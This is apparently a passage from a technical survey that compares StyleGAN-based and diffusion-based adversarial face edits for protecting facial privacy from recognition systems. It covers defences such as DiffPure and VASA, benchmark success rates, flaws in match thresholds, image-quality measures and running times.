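A defender can also use a generator. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, describe Defense-GAN and MagNet as defences of this kind. They reconstruct the input with a generative model and either flag it if the reconstruction differs too much or give the classifier the reconstruction instead. With a GAN, the projected image is

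x_proj = G(w*), where w* = argmin_w ‖G(w) − x_adv‖

The generator can't produce most pixel noise, so the projection leaves it out. A latent edit, however, produces x_adv = G(w0 + δ). If the defender searches the same latent space of the same generator, w* = w0 + δ gives a distance of zero. The projection then returns the attacked image unchanged, and the classifier makes the same mistake.

Projection might still remove edits that lie outside the defender's space. Projecting onto W would undo part of an attack that used W+, a feature map, a residual or tuned weights, but it would also add inversion error to every honest user's photograph. With an encoder as inaccurate as e4e, a recogniser would reject many genuine matches. A more accurate encoder would avoid this, but one with a large feature map can copy arbitrary detail, including an attack's. The defender therefore faces the attacker's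 trade-off in reverse, because an inversion that reproduces photographs more faithfully also tends to reproduce more of the attack.

Flagging images that reconstruct badly would be even less useful, since StyleGAN's own images invert almost perfectly and real photographs don't. An unusually good reconstruction would be a better warning sign, but it only identifies the image as generated, and many generated or retouched portraits are harmless. Shapira and colleagues object to relying on deepfake detectors for a similar reason. Rejecting every flagged image would burden people who use beauty filters, and a detector doesn't identify whose face it is.

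They also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a looser projection towards natural images in general. DiffPure raised the match rate against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points but lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6 points. Neither attack was adapted to DiffPure. A plausible reason for the drop is that BoundStyle's faces contain little noise to remove, while the diffusion model slightly alters the identity that remains.

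Wang and colleagues' own defence, VASA, looks at nearby images as well. It inverts the input into StyleGAN2, makes 1,000 copies with small shifts along a harmless direction such as smiling, and computes

consistency = (copies that get the same label as the input) / (all copies)

Consistency was close to 100% for clean images and below 20% for adversarial ones, because inversion disturbed the adversarial noise and the classifier no longer gave the copies the input's wrong label. On portraits, a threshold chosen from clean images detected 92% of the adversarial images made with C&W, a strong pixel attack, and accepted 99.3% of clean images.

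The listed attacks all perturb pixels. A latent edit should be harder to catch, because the inversion would reproduce it in every copy. Suppose an attack stops just past the decision boundary, at a margin of −0.1, and the smile shifts change the margin by amounts uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3. About two-thirds of the copies would keep the wrong label, so a strict threshold would still flag the image. If the attacker continued to a margin of −0.4, every copy would keep the wrong label and the image would pass as clean, though the larger edit would probably preserve less of the photograph.

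## Diffusion inversion compared with StyleGAN inversion

StyleGAN makes an image in one pass through its network, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Diffusion inversion runs these steps backwards to turn a photograph into noise, and keeps that noise as the photograph's code.

Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of the attacks below, works on a compressed image. An autoencoder does the compression and later restores the full-size picture. Write z₀ for the compressed photograph (unrelated to StyleGAN's z) and z_t for the same photograph after t steps of added noise:

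z_t = √a_t · z₀ + √(1 − a_t) · noise

Here a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. A network predicts the noise in z_t, and subtracting its prediction ε_t gives an estimate of the clean latent:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_t) / √a_t

A sampler called DDIM then takes one denoising step by recombining the two estimates at a slightly lower noise level:

z_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − a_{t−1}) · ε_t

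Replacing t − 1 with t + 1 gives the inversion step. This step is approximate, because an exact reversal would need the noise prediction at z_{t+1}, which the program has not computed yet, and the errors accumulate from step to step. Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* that the reconstructions were too smooth, most noticeably in skin and hair.

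They repair this with null-text inversion. Stable Diffusion takes a text prompt as input, and even an empty prompt has an embedding. At each step, an optimiser adjusts this embedding until denoising produces the latent that the inversion recorded at that step. Like pivotal tuning, this improves the likeness after a rough inversion, but it does not change the model's weights.

DiffAIM, the attack that Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, developed, avoids the drift another way. It uses a sampler that adds a little fresh noise, σ_t · n_t, after each denoising step. The program first adds independent noise to the photograph at every level, then solves for the n_t that leads from each level to the next:

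n_t = (z_{t−1} − μ_t(z_t)) / σ_t

where μ_t is the denoised prediction. Replaying these noise maps returns z₀ exactly, with no optimisation, so the only inversion error left is the autoencoder's. Each map is as large as z₀, so the full code holds many times more numbers than the compressed image. As with StyleGAN's largest feature maps, this largely explains the accuracy.

### How the adversarial change enters

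Salar and colleagues invert the photograph only as far as z₃, a lightly noised version of it, and change z₃ by gradient descent. Each of the 35 iterations runs the three remaining denoising steps, decodes the result into a picture and measures its distance from the target identity on several surrogate recognisers. A second loss keeps the network's self-attention maps close to those of the unattacked photograph. These maps describe which parts of the picture the network relates to each other, so keeping them similar preserves the layout of the face. Without this loss, the attack succeeded more often but FID got worse.

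DiffAIM changes the latent during the last 20 of 100 denoising steps. At each of these steps, it decodes ẑ₀, makes ten small updates along the recognisers' gradient and adds the result, capped at a fixed size, to the latent. When Wang and colleagues did this at all 100 steps, the faces showed noticeable artefacts. The early steps set the overall structure of the face, and the later ones add detail around the eyes, nose and cheeks, which recognisers depend on.

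*DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) has two modes. One uses Stable Diffusion with null-text inversion and a mask that confines the changes to the face. The other uses a diffusion autoencoder, which keeps a separate code for high-level content such as expression and age. This mode blends that code with a target code, much as StyleAdv's guided attack blends two StyleGAN codes.

### The purification effect

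A denoising network is trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, and it can treat a small adversarial change as noise and remove it. Salar and colleagues call this the purification effect. If each step kept 80% of the change, 51% would be left after three steps and 21% after seven. Because the optimiser uses the finished picture, it can compensate with a larger change, but that may reduce the likeness.

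Null-text embeddings reduced the problem. On four portraits that Salar and colleagues show, the commercial recogniser Face++ gave an average similarity to the target of 75.9 without the learned embeddings and 79.3 with them. The benefit was greater when the attack started from a noisier latent. Salar and colleagues optimise the embeddings before the attack begins, and only to improve reconstruction, so the embeddings probably make the denoiser keep detail in general, including the adversarial changes.

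Changing the latent at all three noise levels instead of one raised the success rate against MobileFace from 91.6% to 93.4%, but it worsened FID from 12.7 to 15.7 and increased the time per portrait from 15 to 23 seconds.

StyleGAN inversion can lose part of the photograph before the attack starts, but no later step tends to remove the edit. At least for dodging, the lost identity makes the edit look more effective than it is, while purification weakens a diffusion attack and lowers its success rate.

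StyleAdv, the StyleGAN method, held up better than DiffPrivate when images were deliberately purified with DiffPure, the diffusion-based filter that Shapira and colleagues also tested. In Le and Carlsson's test on CelebA-HQ portraits, StyleAdv still protected 60% of the images after this filtering, compared with 35% for DiffPrivate. DiffPrivate did better with each of the six simpler filters, protecting at least 92% of the images, while StyleAdv protected at most 82%. Le and Carlsson list much greater robustness to defences such as DiffPure as one of DiffPrivate's advantages over earlier methods. Their results support this for the pixel attacks they tested, but not for StyleAdv.

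### Success rates on the shared face benchmark

Most of these studies use the impersonation benchmark on which Li and colleagues tested GIFT. It has 1,000 CelebA-HQ portraits, the LADN set and four target people, and each of four recognisers takes a turn as the victim. The table averages the published success rates over the four victims. GIFT appears twice because its developers and DiffAIM's developers report different results for it.

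| Attack | Generator | CelebA-HQ, % | LADN, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP2Protect | StyleGAN | 61.6 | 68.2 |
| GIFT, from Li and colleagues | StyleGAN | 85.9 | 93.6 |
| GIFT, from the DiffAIM study | StyleGAN | 82.1 | 80.5 |
| DiffProtect | Diffusion autoencoder | 56.9 | 45.3 |
| DiffAM | Two diffusion models | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Salar and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| DiffAIM | Stable Diffusion | 90.0 | 82.3 |

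Wang and colleagues conclude that DiffAIM is the strongest attack, averaging 86.1% overall against 81.3% for GIFT. But GIFT's developers reported an average of 89.7%, which would put GIFT first. Both studies give the same figures for CLIP2Protect, so the benchmark is nominally the same. Their results differ most for the recogniser IR152 on LADN, where GIFT scored 98.2% in one study and 76.2% in the other.

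The gap is wider in identification. GIFT made the target the top match for 57.1% of portraits in its developers' test but for 24.7% in the DiffAIM study, where DiffAIM reached 35.0%. It is hard to say which attack is stronger until someone reruns both with the same code.

The type of generator alone doesn't determine how well an attack works. DiffProtect, an early diffusion attack, did worse than both StyleGAN tools. Salar and colleagues attribute this to purification and to the fact that DiffProtect limits changes to its latent code in order to preserve the face's shape.

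They also compared their attack with CLIP2Protect at dodging, on 500 people from CelebA-HQ. Their attack's success rate averaged 87.7% to CLIP2Protect's 80.8%, although CLIP2Protect did better on FaceNet, with 93.5% to 87.0%. The average lead was about 7 points, compared with 15 for impersonation on the same dataset. The loss of identity in CLIP2Protect's images could explain some of that difference, since it would help with dodging but not impersonation. The high success rates also left less room for a large lead.

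### DiffPrivate against StyleAdv

The same two researchers built DiffPrivate and the StyleGAN-based StyleAdv, so they presumably ran StyleAdv properly. They tested both attacks on three recognisers that neither attack had used, and set each recogniser's threshold at a false acceptance rate of 0.001. On average, DiffPrivate hid the sitter in 91% of CelebA-HQ portraits and 95% of portraits from the more varied FFHQ set, compared with 54% and 35% for StyleAdv. LPIPS was also lower for DiffPrivate, at 0.05 and 0.06 compared with 0.14 and 0.16.

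Le and Carlsson credit Stable Diffusion with keeping backgrounds, hair, hands, phones and hats that StyleGAN tends to distort. Some of the credit should go to the mask, which confines changes to the face. Yang and colleagues greatly improved StyleGAN's results by copying hard regions from the photograph, and StyleAdv could do the same.

This study also gives some evidence about how much inversion contributed to StyleAdv's earlier results. Le and Carlsson measure distance here as the angle between two embeddings divided by π. If they did the same for StyleAdv, an average e4e reconstruction, which has a similarity of 0.51 to the photograph, would be at a distance of 0.33. That is below StyleAdv's lowest stopping threshold of 0.36, so inversion alone would usually not have hidden the sitter. If they used cosine distance instead, inversion alone would usually have been enough. StyleAdv's low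 success rates in the newer test fit angular distance better.

### Does GIFT leave artefacts?

Wang and colleagues write that GIFT "often introduces noticeable artifacts and unnatural modifications". Their image-quality figures are these:

| Attack | PSNR, dB (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP2Protect | 19.5 | 0.64 | 54.0 |
| GIFT | 18.7 | 0.66 | 46.2 |
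| DiffAM | 15.3 | 0.55 | 71.5 |
| DiffAIM | 27.7 | 0.81 | 15.6 |

GIFT changes the photograph much more than DiffAIM. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the PSNR scores correspond to a typical pixel change of 0.116 for GIFT and 0.041 for DiffAIM. Li and colleagues reported a better FID of 31.3 for GIFT, but that is still twice DiffAIM's.

Inversion error probably explains only a small part of how much GIFT changes an image. Kang and colleagues reached 26.5 decibels on aligned portraits with GIFT's kind of inversion. If GIFT's reconstructions were about as close, and its edits were unrelated to the inversion error, inversion would account for a sixth of the squared error and the adversarial edit for the rest. GIFT's search doesn't penalize pixel or perceptual distance, so a large edit is plausible.

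The figures therefore support the complaint about substantial modifications. They are weaker evidence of artefacts, because a clean change to the shape of a nose also lowers PSNR, and nobody asked independent viewers to rate the pictures. They also don't show that StyleGAN causes these problems, because DiffAM, which uses two diffusion models, did worse than GIFT on all three measures. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about diffusion attacks, which they think may leave visible artefacts when designed for stronger transfer.

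Even the ranking of attacks by FID depends on the study. Salar and colleagues report an FID of 26.1 for DiffAM, much better than CLIP2Protect's 37.1, whereas the DiffAIM study finds DiffAM much worse than CLIP2Protect. The newest diffusion attacks have low FID scores in their developers' own tests, at 15.3 for Salar and colleagues' attack and 15.6 for DiffAIM. Only Adv-Makeup scored better in Salar and colleagues' comparison, at 4.2, but it changes only the make-up around the eyes and had a success rate of just 14.7%.

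### Comparisons from 2026

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) compared eleven attacks on portraits from FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. DiffAttack averaged 84.9%, DiffAIM 82.9% and CLIP2Protect 61.2%. The comparison did not include GIFT. DiffAttack adds a fixed amount of noise to the compressed photograph and tunes a small correction to the model's weights for each source-target pair, so it doesn't recover a code that reproduces the photograph.

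They give DiffAIM an FID of 23.2, considerably worse than the 15.6 its developers reported. Their quality scores for TIP-IM and DiffAM are nearly identical to Salar and colleagues', even though those scores come from CelebA-HQ and LADN. The table therefore seems to combine results from different sets of images, so it can't be used to rank the attacks by quality.

A second paper gives reason to doubt the success rates. DiffAIM counts a match when similarity reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.409 for FaceNet, that is supposed to give a false acceptance rate of 1%. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that ten of the thirteen face-privacy methods it examined use these same thresholds, which date back to at least 2021. The thresholds are about right for aligned face crops, but on whole images, which several of the methods use, they accept 2.3% to 5.4% of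 pairs that show different people.

A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran DiffAM and corrected the thresholds, its impersonation rate fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. They could not fully explain why even their uncorrected rate was far below the 75.8% that DiffAM's developers published. In the shared benchmark, unprotected photographs matched the target 4.6% of the time, which also suggests that the thresholds were too low, although chance resemblance to one of only four targets could also explain that rate.

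The released code also prepares images differently. GIFT's code uses the whole image, while the code for CLIP2Protect and for Salar and colleagues' attack crops to a detected face. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not rerun these three attacks or DiffAIM, so nobody knows whether corrected thresholds would change their ranking.

Commercial recognisers avoid the threshold problem because they return a similarity score. On 100 CelebA-HQ portraits, Face++ scored average similarity to the target at 81 for Salar and colleagues' attack, 64 for CLIP2Protect and 36 for unprotected photographs. Tencent's service gave 77, 37 and 10. The attack's advantage over CLIP2Protect therefore looks real, but no such test compares it with GIFT.

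### Running time

On an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card, Salar and colleagues' attack took about 15 seconds per portrait, DiffProtect 19 and CLIP2Protect 30. StyleGAN is not inherently slower, because most of the work in CLIP2Protect and GIFT is inversion, which a feature-map encoder could do in less than a tenth of a second. Each attack step would then need one pass through the generator, compared with three denoising steps in Salar and colleagues' attack. None of these studies tested a StyleGAN attack with such an encoder.

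### Where StyleGAN is still useful

Stable Diffusion was trained on images of all kinds, so one model can invert a portrait, a street or a crab. StyleGAN usually needs a separate generator for each subject, and it inverts faces better than most other subjects. All the comparisons above use faces, so diffusion's advantage in reconstruction may well be larger on other subjects. Being able to invert many subjects with one model matters less where a good specialised generator exists, as it does for faces.

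StyleGAN's clearest remaining advantage is control over single attributes. In style space, an experimenter can adjust one number, see the hair turn grey, and record how the classifier's output changes. A value in Stable Diffusion's latent corresponds to a position in the image, and its effect depends on every later denoising step. *DiffPrivate*'s autoencoder mode comes closer to single-attribute control, with 39 editable attributes. Its edits rely on a classifier trained on CelebA-HQ, and for some attributes, including pale skin, protection on FFHQ dropped to between 70% and 80%.

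Neither type of model guarantees that an edit changes only one attribute. *Machine Pareidolia* notes that changing the latent code in either can also shift the lighting or colour saturation of the whole picture. An experimenter can at least check a style channel for such side effects in advance by changing it alone on a few hundred generated faces.
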